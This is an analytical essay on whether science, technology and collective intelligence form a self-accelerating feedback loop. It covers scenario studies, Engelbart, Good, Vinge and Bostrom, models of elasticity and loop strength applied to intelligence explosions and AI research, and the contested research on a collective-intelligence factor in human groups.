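# Feedback between science, technology and collective intelligence in long-range scenarios

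## The claim and where it comes from

Many long-range scenarios about science claim that as people and machines get better at solving problems, science and technology advance faster, and that these advances in turn make people and machines better at solving problems. The ability of a group of people, or of people and machines, to solve problems together is usually called collective intelligence. If the claim is right, this feedback will speed up progress, and laws, schools and research budgets that assume a steady pace will fall behind. Versions of the idea go back at least to the mid-twentieth century.

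The Millennium Project, an international futures-research group, states the claim briefly in *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012), which contains four stories the group wrote in 2003 and later reprinted. The first story, "S&T Develops a Mind of Its Own", looks back from 2025. Its central sentence is "As intelligence increased, science and technology accelerated, which in turn further accelerated collective intelligence."

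### The story

The rise in intelligence starts with the brain. A large research consortium of governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups lays the groundwork for cheap genetic medicine and for nutritional supplements suited to each person's nervous system. Wearable computers also contribute to the rise. Glasses and clothing called CyberNow keep their wearers online through a protocol called Tele-Everywhere-Feedback (TEF) and bring them lessons, paid work and medical checks. Games first push the price of the equipment down, and then employers, insurers and governments start giving it away.

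In the story, schooling changes with the equipment. Developers spend $100 million on ten minutes of teaching software, which two billion people use at a cost of five cents each. Pupils play roles inside simulated chemical reactions and program their own experiments. Those who get close to the research frontier begin working with real scientists on unsolved problems, and the best receive job offers. The software thus links education to discovery by recruiting people into the subjects it teaches.

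The other main element is a shared database. A fictional body, the International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO), links the data banks of governments, companies and universities through one interface. It has a small staff, and peer reviewers, professional societies and corporate research associations each update their own part of the database. Constant cross-checking improves the whole database. A user can go from an overview of carbon capture to the cost figures of individual laboratories in moments.

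Science then advances faster than governments can regulate it. By the time a regulation takes effect, the technology has moved beyond what regulators had in mind, and work that one country outlaws moves to another. Some governments, alarmed, try and fail to slow science down by international agreement. Officials have come to rely on ISTO so heavily that it sets priorities and acts as an informal regulator by default. Software inside products detects and repairs faults and prompts governments to carry out their duties, and the writers ask whether humans or technology are in charge.

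A test of this story depends on what is supposed to be rising. The Millennium Project attributes the faster pace to an increased number of intelligent people, which could mean that more people enter research or that each researcher thinks better. When Jerome Glenn, the head of the project, summarised the story three years later in *Global Scenarios and Implications for Constructing Future Livestock Scenarios* (Glenn, 2006), he put "human knowledge" where the original has intelligence. Knowledge can grow without anybody becoming a better problem-solver, so testing the two versions requires different evidence. In the story, the forces behind Moore's law, the long trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, also sped up everything connected to computers. These forces are outside the loop, so some of the acceleration would happen even if intelligence had no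 effect on science.

### How the project built it, and what for

The work took three years. The staff began by asking science attachés at embassies in Washington which questions about the future of science deserved the time of their countries' leading scientists. The replies became the first round of a Delphi survey, a method in which a panel answers a questionnaire, sees the pooled results and answers again. About 250 scientists, futurists and business planners rated the questions, proposed others, and judged possible answers for importance and likelihood.

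In the second year, the project's branches around the world interviewed 100 research managers and policy advisers. According to Glenn, 40 per cent came from governments, 24 per cent from universities, 20 per cent from corporations and the rest from non-governmental and international organisations. A second two-round Delphi followed in 2003 to gather and rate driving forces and events that might go into the stories. In its last round, the staff sent participants draft passages with blanks to fill in, and the pattern of their answers guided the final text.

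This procedure collects informed opinion about what might matter. Nobody involved measured whether supplements or wearable computers speed up discovery. The project's branches chose the survey participants, so their views are not a representative sample of what scientists think. Filling in blanks is also a limited check on the reasoning, because participants can only supply a figure or an event within a passage that somebody else has drafted.

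The method is reasonable for its purpose. Glenn defines a scenario as a story that connects the present to a future condition through plausible causes and effects. An exploratory scenario, the type at issue here, starts from a set of assumptions and follows where events might lead. A normative scenario starts from a future that people want and works out how they could get there. Planners usually write several exploratory scenarios on different assumptions and look for strategies that would hold up in all of them, which is why the project also wrote three stories in which controls or public revolt restrain research. Glenn thinks that asking what percentage of a futurist's stories came true misses the point. He notes that analysts wrote scenarios about a third world war to find ways of preventing one.

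That defence applies better to the story than to the feedback loop it describes. Glenn warns that readers can absorb a writer's picture of cause and effect without noticing, and that writers trying to be interesting tend to leave out important but boring detail about how one thing leads to another. The central sentence of the 2025 story is open to this complaint, because it compresses the whole mechanism into fourteen words. Glenn also treats acceleration as more than an assumption to explore. He argues that even a business-as-usual scenario should contain surprises, because the rate of change is accelerating and the last 25 years will look slow compared with the next 25. This is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine.

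Glenn returned to the idea in *What is the age of conscious-technology?*, a 2015 World Economic Forum essay. He proposed that people should share a belief in a feedback loop between consciousness and technology, as a "perceptual glue" for a global civilisation, comparable to the religious myths and national stories that held earlier ones together. He also forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) able to rewrite its own code would grow more intelligent from moment to moment, an idea with origins much older than the 2025 story.

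### Earlier versions of the loop

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, developed a version of the claim centred on people. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) argues that nobody solves complicated problems with the brain alone. People also rely on artifacts, from pencils to computers; on language, which divides the world into concepts; on methods for organising their work; and on training in using all of these. Engelbart treated the person and these aids as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which the human is trained.

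They are taken together because a change in one part alters what the others can do. Engelbart gave the example of an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any line of print the user sweeps it across. Copying is a basic skill, but a writer who can assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones will write more freely and follow more lines of thought at once. The same writer can then keep more elaborate files and invent ways of working that used to be too laborious to try.

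Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first. It is fairly easy to tell whether a programmer has improved, because a program either works or fails, and research on new tools would itself involve a great deal of programming. He wanted a group of four to six people to develop means of doing their own job better, using each finished tool to make the next. He called this the "regenerative" or positive-feedback feature of the plan, and described the researchers' activity as lifting itself by its bootstraps, which is why the strategy was later called bootstrapping. As he pointed out, this works because the tools are for people who deal with complex intellectual problems, and the researchers happen to be such people.

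Engelbart presented this as a hypothesis and proposed a test. If the group had no obvious gains after about a year, it would be time to bring in more formal science. His most striking numbers come from a fictional demonstration, in which a user named Joe reports that three people with the new equipment are more than three times as effective as one, and perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. These figures illustrate a hope and were not based on any experiment.

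Engelbart later turned from individuals to whole organisations. *Augmenting Society's Collective IQ* distinguishes an organisation's ordinary business (A), its efforts to improve that business (B), and its efforts to get better at improving (C). He thought most organisations barely noticed C, although gains in C also benefit B and A. He also held that the complexity and urgency of the world's problems grow much faster than people's combined ability to cope with them. If so, a feedback loop that works well might only stop humanity from falling further behind, far short of the miracles in the 2025 story.

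The British statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which machines, rather than people, design better machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The idea was in circulation before this paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists a 1951 argument by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and a 1959 account of the explosion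 by Good himself.

Good's definition implies that better machines would be built, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by a smaller margin, or take longer to design, so progress would slow even though every machine was more intelligent than the last. Good came closest to addressing this in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support this guess about how much more intelligence the extra money would buy.

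In the meantime, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. He thought the feats of such pairs would encourage large grants for further development. Success would then also speed up research by attracting funding, whether or not anyone had become more intelligent.

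Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, allowed for both the human and the machine version. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence: in computers, in large networks together with their users, through very close links between a person and a computer, and through biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress would then be much more rapid and would probably include the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds to Good's argument the claim that each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before.

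He based this on an analogy. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, only as fast as organisms live and die. Humans can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and minds that ran such simulations faster still would open up a comparable gap. The analogy fits work that consists of thinking, but we can infer little from it about research that has to wait for an experiment to finish.

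Vinge called the human routes "intelligence amplification". He thought they would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions for research included chess teams of humans and computers, software to make a group more effective than its members, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the change before anything else did. The Internet route most resembles the world of TEF and CyberNow.

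The claim rests on a broad notion of intelligence. Vinge counts every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, each new library and telephone line has made humanity more intelligent, and it is hard to say what the claim that intelligence speeds up science adds to the claim that information does. He is more precise about how the process could fail. If engineers could not automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires, performance would level off, and the world would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

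Engelbart, Good and Vinge disagree about what improves and who improves it. In Engelbart's plan, people deliberately improve the system of people and tools they work in, so the pace depends on how quickly they can learn new methods. In Good's argument, what improves is the design of a machine, and human learning no longer sets the pace once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. Vinge accepts either possibility and adds a third, that networks might "wake up" without anyone having planned it. The Millennium Project's story combines a system much like Engelbart's, including its training and shared tools, with a pace much like Good's. That combination needs its own argument, because billions of people in the story still have to learn, agree and reorganise at every turn, and Good's reasoning includes no such step.

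### Positive feedback and exponential growth

These versions all involve positive feedback, a process whose output raises its own input. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder, and enters again. "Positive" means only that an increase leads to a further increase. The result may be unwelcome, and growth may not continue, since positive feedback can also fade or hold steady.

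Suppose three research groups each start with a problem-solving ability of 100, and in the first year each group's work yields tools that raise its ability by 10 per cent, to 110. In the first group, the feedback fades, and the percentage gain halves every year, to 5 per cent, then 2.5. In the second, the gain stays at 10 per cent. In the third, the feedback strengthens, and the percentage gain grows by a tenth each year, to 11 per cent, then 12.1. After three years, the groups' abilities are about 118, 133 and 137. After ten years, they are about 121, 259 and 436.

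The second group grows exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage in each period. The amount added rises every year (10 points, then 11, then 12.1) because the same 10 per cent applies to a larger total, and the total doubles about every seven years. Exponential growth can also be slow, as when a quantity grows by 1 per cent a century, although in everyday speech the word means very fast. The third group grows faster than exponentially, because its percentage growth rate is itself rising.

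All three groups are consistent with the claim that better tools raise ability and greater ability produces better tools. The 2025 story, in which regulators fall further behind every year, requires growth at least like that in the second group. Vinge's ever-shorter time scale requires the third group's growth, if each new generation of minds improves on the last by a similar proportion. The second and third groups are only four points apart after three years, so a short record of fast progress is weak evidence about which kind of growth is occurring.

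## Writing the claim as a loop with measurable strength

The central sentence of the 2025 story is easier to test as four links, any of which could turn out to be strong, weak or missing:

1. Collective intelligence raises research effort. This means effective research effort: the number of researchers, human or machine, adjusted for how capable and well equipped they are. In the story, the teaching software recruits pupils into laboratories, and the supplements make each researcher sharper.
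2. Research effort produces discoveries. Twice the effort may produce less than twice as many, because separate teams sometimes chase the same result.
3. Discoveries add to technology. Discoveries are a flow, so many a year, while technology is the stock that builds up from them.
4. Technology raises collective intelligence. CyberNow glasses and the shared ISTO database make people better at solving problems, and the loop closes.

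Technology also affects discovery directly, whether or not anyone becomes better at solving problems. Existing results help researchers by giving them something to build on. But each discovery can happen only once, and the easy ones tend to come first, which makes the next ones harder. The net direct effect could be positive or negative.

### Elasticity and the rule for combining links

Economists measure the strength of a link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more research effort yields 0.5 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.5. When the output equals the input raised to some fixed power, the elasticity is that power. An elasticity of 0.5 then corresponds to a square root, so doubling the discoveries takes four times the effort.

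"Causes" and "held fixed" are hard conditions to meet. If computers improve during the same years in which governments hire more scientists, researchers must separate the two effects before they can use a rise in discoveries to estimate the elasticity to either one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rule for combining elasticities. They are mostly academic economists, and their lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They diagram each quantity as a point and each influence as an arrow labeled with its elasticity. To find the strength of the whole loop, they trace every path from the existing level of technology to new progress, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the products.

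They devised the rule for AI research, where the stock that builds up is the efficiency of AI algorithms and the capabilities of AI systems take the place of collective intelligence. The arithmetic is the same when the problem-solvers are people, or people and machines together. For the four links above, it gives:

loop strength = direct elasticity + (technology to collective intelligence × collective intelligence to research effort × research effort to discoveries)

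The third link, from discoveries to technology, has no elasticity of its own here, because discoveries simply add to the stock.

The number to compare the total with is one. A growth rate is the year's new progress divided by the level already reached. If technology is 1 per cent higher and new progress is also 1 per cent higher, the growth rate stays the same. This leaves three possibilities:

- Below one, new progress rises by a smaller percentage than technology does, so the growth rate falls and the feedback fades.
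- At exactly one, growth is exponential.
- Above one, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

"Self-sustaining" means growth keeps speeding up with no increase in inputs from outside the loop. Science may well accelerate when a government doubles its research budget every few years, even if the loop is weak. Past acceleration is therefore poor evidence of a loop strength above one, unless the analyst has subtracted the effect of the extra money and people.

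### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises collective intelligence by 0.5 per cent, that 1 per cent more collective intelligence raises research effort by 0.8 per cent, and that 1 per cent more effort yields 0.5 per cent more discoveries a year. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The path through collective intelligence has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the direct path has an elasticity of 0.4, the loop strength is 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6.

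Technology starts at 100 and gains 10 in the first year. The yearly gain then rises every year and reaches nearly 16 in the tenth, but the growth rate falls over the same decade from 10 per cent to 7.4 per cent. After about 25 years, the growth rate is half its initial value. People living through this would see more new technology every year than the year before, and each improvement would help to produce the next, even though percentage growth was slowing.

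The table changes only one link, from technology to collective intelligence, and leaves the other numbers alone.

| Elasticity of collective intelligence to technology | Loop strength | Technology after ten years | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 228 | 7.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 259 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 316 | 15% |

Every link is positive in all three rows, but only the last row runs away, so positive feedback alone does not imply a runaway. Showing that better tools make people better thinkers, and that better thinkers make more discoveries, establishes that the loop exists but not that its strength exceeds one. When each link's strength is below one, adding links weakens the loop, because the strengths multiply. Three links of 0.8 each may all look strong, but their combined strength is only about 0.5.

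A loop that fades can still matter. If technology had no effect on collective intelligence, the loop strength in the example would be 0.4 and technology would reach 217 after ten years, so the feedback in the first row adds about 11 points. Fading loops can also produce many shapes of growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through the curves that the same kind of equation produces. Growth is linear at a strength of zero, follows the square of time at one-half, and follows the thousandth power of time at 0.999. Any exponential eventually overtakes all of these, but for a long time nobody could tell the last one from an exponential.

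Computer chips show positive feedback without runaway growth. Better chips power better tools for designing chips, an example from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But Cunningham and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, put the elasticity of new progress with respect to existing technology well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady improvement in those industries has needed ever more research effort.

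### When several things build up at once

Adding up the paths works when only one stock builds up. The 2025 story has several, including medicine, computing and the money available for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) covers this more general case. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth accelerates by itself if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

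A group of fields can then accelerate even if none of them could alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computing and biology each have a loop strength of 0.5, and that a 1 per cent improvement in either raises new progress in the other by 0.6 per cent. If both fields improve by 1 per cent, new progress in each rises by 1.1 per cent, which puts the pair above the threshold. An analyst who studied the fields separately would conclude that both loops fade.

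Good expected the achievements of human-machine pairs to attract large grants. An analyst who holds the budget fixed would treat these grants as an outside input, but one who lets budgets respond to results would count them as part of the loop, which makes the loop stronger.

### Bostrom's rate equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter formulation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6*, describes this equation as true by definition. Any conclusion about speed therefore has to come from further claims about how effort and resistance change.

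Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because the achievement would attract investment and later because the AI would do the work itself. He used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement. He also thought resistance was likely to decline, and concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years.

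He was much less hopeful about the routes that the 2025 story relies on. According to Grace's summary, he expected steeply diminishing returns from diet and public health, and thought genetic enhancement would be slow because children have to grow up. He saw high resistance in organisations because the world already puts vast effort into improving them and becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He found the internet more promising, though he expected its resistance to rise as people used up the easy improvements.

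Grace tried to quantify crossover by imagining that Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the change saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, and they complete the next improvement 1.0005 times as quickly. In the terms used here, the elasticity of the company's research effort to its own product is about 0.005. The share of time spent searching is a guess, but the example shows that a tool nearly everybody uses can contribute almost nothing to its own improvement. Grace also reports that the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of Bostrom's conclusion, asked why the argument for an explosion would not apply equally to other tools that help to improve themselves, such as those Engelbart proposed.

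Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom's equation has no units for intelligence, effort or resistance, and shows how much the predicted growth depends on the missing detail. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, with some fixed help from outside researchers, intelligence grows exponentially when resistance is constant but approaches linear growth when resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence.

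Both results fit the rule for loop strength. In Bostrom's equation, loop strength is the elasticity of effort minus the elasticity of resistance, both with respect to intelligence. Once outside help is negligible, Benthall's two cases have loop strengths of one (one minus zero) and zero (one minus one). Self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop strength above one. Bostrom argued about the direction in which effort and resistance would move, which is not enough to show that the difference between their elasticities exceeds one.

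Benthall goes too far in two places. He writes that Bostrom does not mention that resistance could increase with intelligence, but Grace's summary lists rising resistance for several of the routes. He also counts exponential growth as an intelligence explosion, although exponential growth can be slow.

### Which quantity is growing

Two analysts can apply the same rule to the same events and disagree because they track different things. For example, the 2025 story leaves open whether science gains more researchers or better ones. Both increase effective research effort, and a single total does not distinguish between them.

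In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to that treatment because, if only the total mattered, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

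Ord makes a related complaint that models tracking only efficiency describe what he calls an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which the same quality of work becomes very cheap. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, since a system could also do research on making itself more intelligent, and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. A loop through the narrow capabilities could accelerate while the rest of the economy did not. In the 2025 story, everything speeds up together, from medicine to carbon capture, so evidence of a strong loop in one field would support only part of the story.

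### Whether the elasticities stay the same

The invented example assumed that the elasticities never change. In practice they may, and a loop whose strength is above one today can drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". It can happen because an improvement reaches a ceiling. Software that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, can only double its efficiency. It can also happen when the loop speeds up only part of a job. If two necessary processes each take half the computing, reducing one's share to zero doubles the overall efficiency, and after that the improvement stops.

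Elasticities can also rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is happening in AI research. Their rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold but strengthening. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Tadepalli therefore distinguishes local acceleration, in which the growth rate is rising at the current level of technology, from an explosion, in which it keeps rising as technology improves without limit. Measurements can only cover levels of technology already reached. Ord treats an elasticity above one over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing, since a high but falling elasticity may be weaker evidence for an explosion than a lower one that is rising.

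### The scale of measurement

Even if we measure the right quantity, the conclusion can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where the Elo rating of a program or human player is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and on the usual scale, 400 extra Elo points multiply those odds by ten.

If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 40 Elo points a year, its rating rises in a straight line. Leaving draws aside, its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after ten years and 100 to 1 after twenty, which is exponential growth of about 26 per cent a year. An analyst fitting a feedback loop to this record would find a strength of zero on the Elo scale and one on the odds scale, although the games are the same. Ord doubts that either description is clearly better.

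Reliability has the same problem. When a system's success rate improves from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then 99.99, its failures fall from one in 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and then one in 10,000. The average run between failures grows tenfold at each step, while the success rate rises by less each time because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Some changes of scale leave a loop's strength on the same side of one. Squaring the measure of technology in the invented example, for instance, would turn strengths of 0.6 and 1.4 into 0.8 and 1.2. Taking logarithms, as the Elo scale does, can move a loop's strength from one side of one to the other. Tadepalli notes that the technology level "has no natural units" and works with ratios of elasticities that do not depend on the units. Cunningham and colleagues measure the efficiency of algorithms by how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance,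 so twice the efficiency means half the computing, a definite quantity. They estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026.

Collective intelligence has no measure so definite, but the rule is less strict for it because it comes in the middle of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the scale cancels out for AI capabilities, which occupy the same position in their model. If a different scale doubles the elasticity of capabilities to technology, it halves the elasticity of research effort to capabilities, and the product does not change. This works only if both links use the same measure. Multiplying an estimate of how far wearable computers raise test scores by an estimate of how far better communication within teams improves research would give a meaningless number.

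## Defining and measuring collective intelligence

To calculate the strength of the loop, an analyst needs to know how much technology raises collective intelligence and how much collective intelligence raises research effort. To estimate either, the analyst first has to choose a measure of collective intelligence. Writers on the subject use the term for at least four quantities: a group's score on a test, the number of researchers adjusted for ability and equipment, the speed at which a community solves problems, and a broad capacity of people, software and information together. These can move in different directions. For example, a country that hires thousands of mediocre scientists has more researchers, but its average research team may score lower on a test.

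### A test score for groups

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, summarizes this pattern in a single score for general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied the same method to groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They defined a group's collective intelligence as its general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, and called the common factor *c*.

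In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text together. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in their scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score predicted its result fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, but the average intelligence of its members did not predict it reliably.

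The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and used more tasks, and the main factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance. The final task was an architectural design problem modelled on research and development. Among 63 people who did it alone, individual intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, members' average intelligence correlated with performance at 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the two correlations.

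The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the largest factor accounts for at least 20 per cent of the variation even if the tasks are uncorrelated. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was 0.28, which raises that minimum to about 42 per cent. The figure for tests of individual intelligence is similar, usually between 30 and 50 per cent.

Woolley and her colleagues also looked for features of a group that went with a high score:

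| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social perceptiveness | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

In the test of social perceptiveness, people judged what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Women did better on this test, which explained most of the link between the proportion of women in a group and the group's score. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation scored lower, although only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded speaking turns. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the score. All these correlations are modest. Squaring each one gives the share of variation that the measure has in common with the group's score, which is about 2 per cent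 for average intelligence, 7 per cent for social perceptiveness and 17 per cent for speaking turns.

### The dispute over the group factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups were barely trying. A group that barely tries does badly on every task, so including such groups can make scores on different tasks correlate even if no general ability exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

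Bates and Gupta (2016) accept the collective intelligence factor but argue that it mostly reflects the intelligence of a group's members. Their paper, *Smart groups of smart people*, reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. If they are right, a test for groups adds little to tests for individuals.

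Riedl, Kim and colleagues answered the critics in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a pooled analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together best predicted its score, followed by its members' skill and then its make-up. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that group process was about twice as important as individual skill.

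The pooled analysis is large but not independent. Riedl and Woolley's team had run all 22 studies themselves with a set of tests developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*, and had published only about half of them. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot show that other tests would produce the same factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a wider review, gives reason to doubt that they would. It covers 19 samples, seven of them from researchers with no connection to Woolley's group. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, but all the independent attempts failed at least partly. Since the independent teams mostly used different tasks, the difference in results may come from the choice of tests as much as from who ran them.

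Neither *c* nor members' average intelligence is clearly the better predictor of a group's performance on a later task. That review found a correlation of 0.26 for *c* and 0.06 for average intelligence. However, Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier reviews of group performance in general, which together put the correlation for average intelligence at 0.28.

Recent work has moved away from a single simple factor. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted the scores better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between such models. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) returns to the 22 studies and divides the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and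 colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 105 pairs, in which the partners' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.65 with the pair's score. Social perceptiveness still helped, but equal turn-taking did not. The problems had a single right answer, and one of the tests given to pairs was a parallel form of the individual test, which probably raised the correlation.

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the tasks. Members' ability matters most when a group takes something like an intelligence test, but the way they work together matters more when the group has to negotiate or coordinate its typing. Blanchard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of studies in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured problems, those with a clear route to one correct solution. Research at the frontier seldom has such a route, so the factor may be hard to apply to science.

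A test could still supply part of the evidence for the loop. In 2010, Woolley and her colleagues asked whether better electronic collaboration tools would raise a group's score, and an experiment could answer that. Linking scores to discoveries would be harder. The tests cover groups of two to six people for a few hours, and researchers have tried to predict performance on later tasks such as checkers, student presentations and a video game. Each score is also relative to the other groups in the same sample, so tracking collective intelligence over decades would require giving the same test, marked in the same way, to comparable groups before and after the technology changed.

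### Counting researchers or timing solutions

A count of researchers avoids these problems. Governments and companies keep records of research staff and their pay, so a count can cover the whole world over many decades. Adjusting the count for better tools can be simple. For example, if new software saves each of 10,000 researchers a tenth of their working time, they can do the work of about 11,100 without it.

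That calculation treats saved time as equivalent to extra people. It is harder to say how many average researchers equal an outstanding one, and Tadepalli's objection about first-year students is that for some work no number would be enough. Defining collective intelligence as effective research effort also changes what needs proof. The elasticity between the two is then automatically one, and the question becomes how much technology adds to that effort.

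According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, Engelbart used "collective IQ" to mean how quickly and effectively a team or organisation can identify and address a complex, urgent problem. This ability is close to what people want from science, and the definition applies to a laboratory or a whole country. Researchers could measure it by listing problems in advance and recording how long each takes to solve.

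The speed at which a community solves problems is a better measure of the feedback loop's output than of collective intelligence itself. A community could become better at solving problems while its average time per solution rose, because only the hard problems were left. Speed also depends on money, because a rich country may solve a problem sooner by putting ten times as many people to work on it. And if collective intelligence means the speed of solving problems, the statement that it speeds up problem-solving is true by definition.

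### Broad definitions

Glenn defines collective intelligence still more broadly, as something that emerges from the synergy of people, software and information. The combination learns continually from feedback and produces better decisions than any of the three could alone. This definition fits the ISTO database in the 2025 story. It also draws attention to the connections between the parts, since a good database is of little use to people who cannot search it.

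Glenn's definition, however, is too broad for testing the feedback loop. It includes software and information, which are products of technology, so an improvement in technology can count as a rise in collective intelligence before anyone has solved a problem faster. It also includes better decisions, so an information system that made decisions worse would not qualify as collective intelligence and could not show that collective intelligence had failed to help.

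Engelbart's idea of bootstrapping is stricter about which work belongs in the loop. The Doug Engelbart Institute excludes a team that improves a technique for manufacturing or cattle ranching, since the result does not help the team with its own work. It expects gains to compound for teams that do benefit from their own tools. By this standard, most of the carbon-capture research in the 2025 story would be outside the loop, however useful its results.

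### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

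The distinction matters for research because these gains help with different kinds of work. Suppose a problem takes ten month-long steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A mind that works ten times as fast finishes in a month. Ten minds of ordinary speed still need ten months, because only one can work at a time. If the steps are independent, ten minds can also finish in a month. If one of the steps requires an idea that none of them can have, neither more speed nor more minds will solve the problem.

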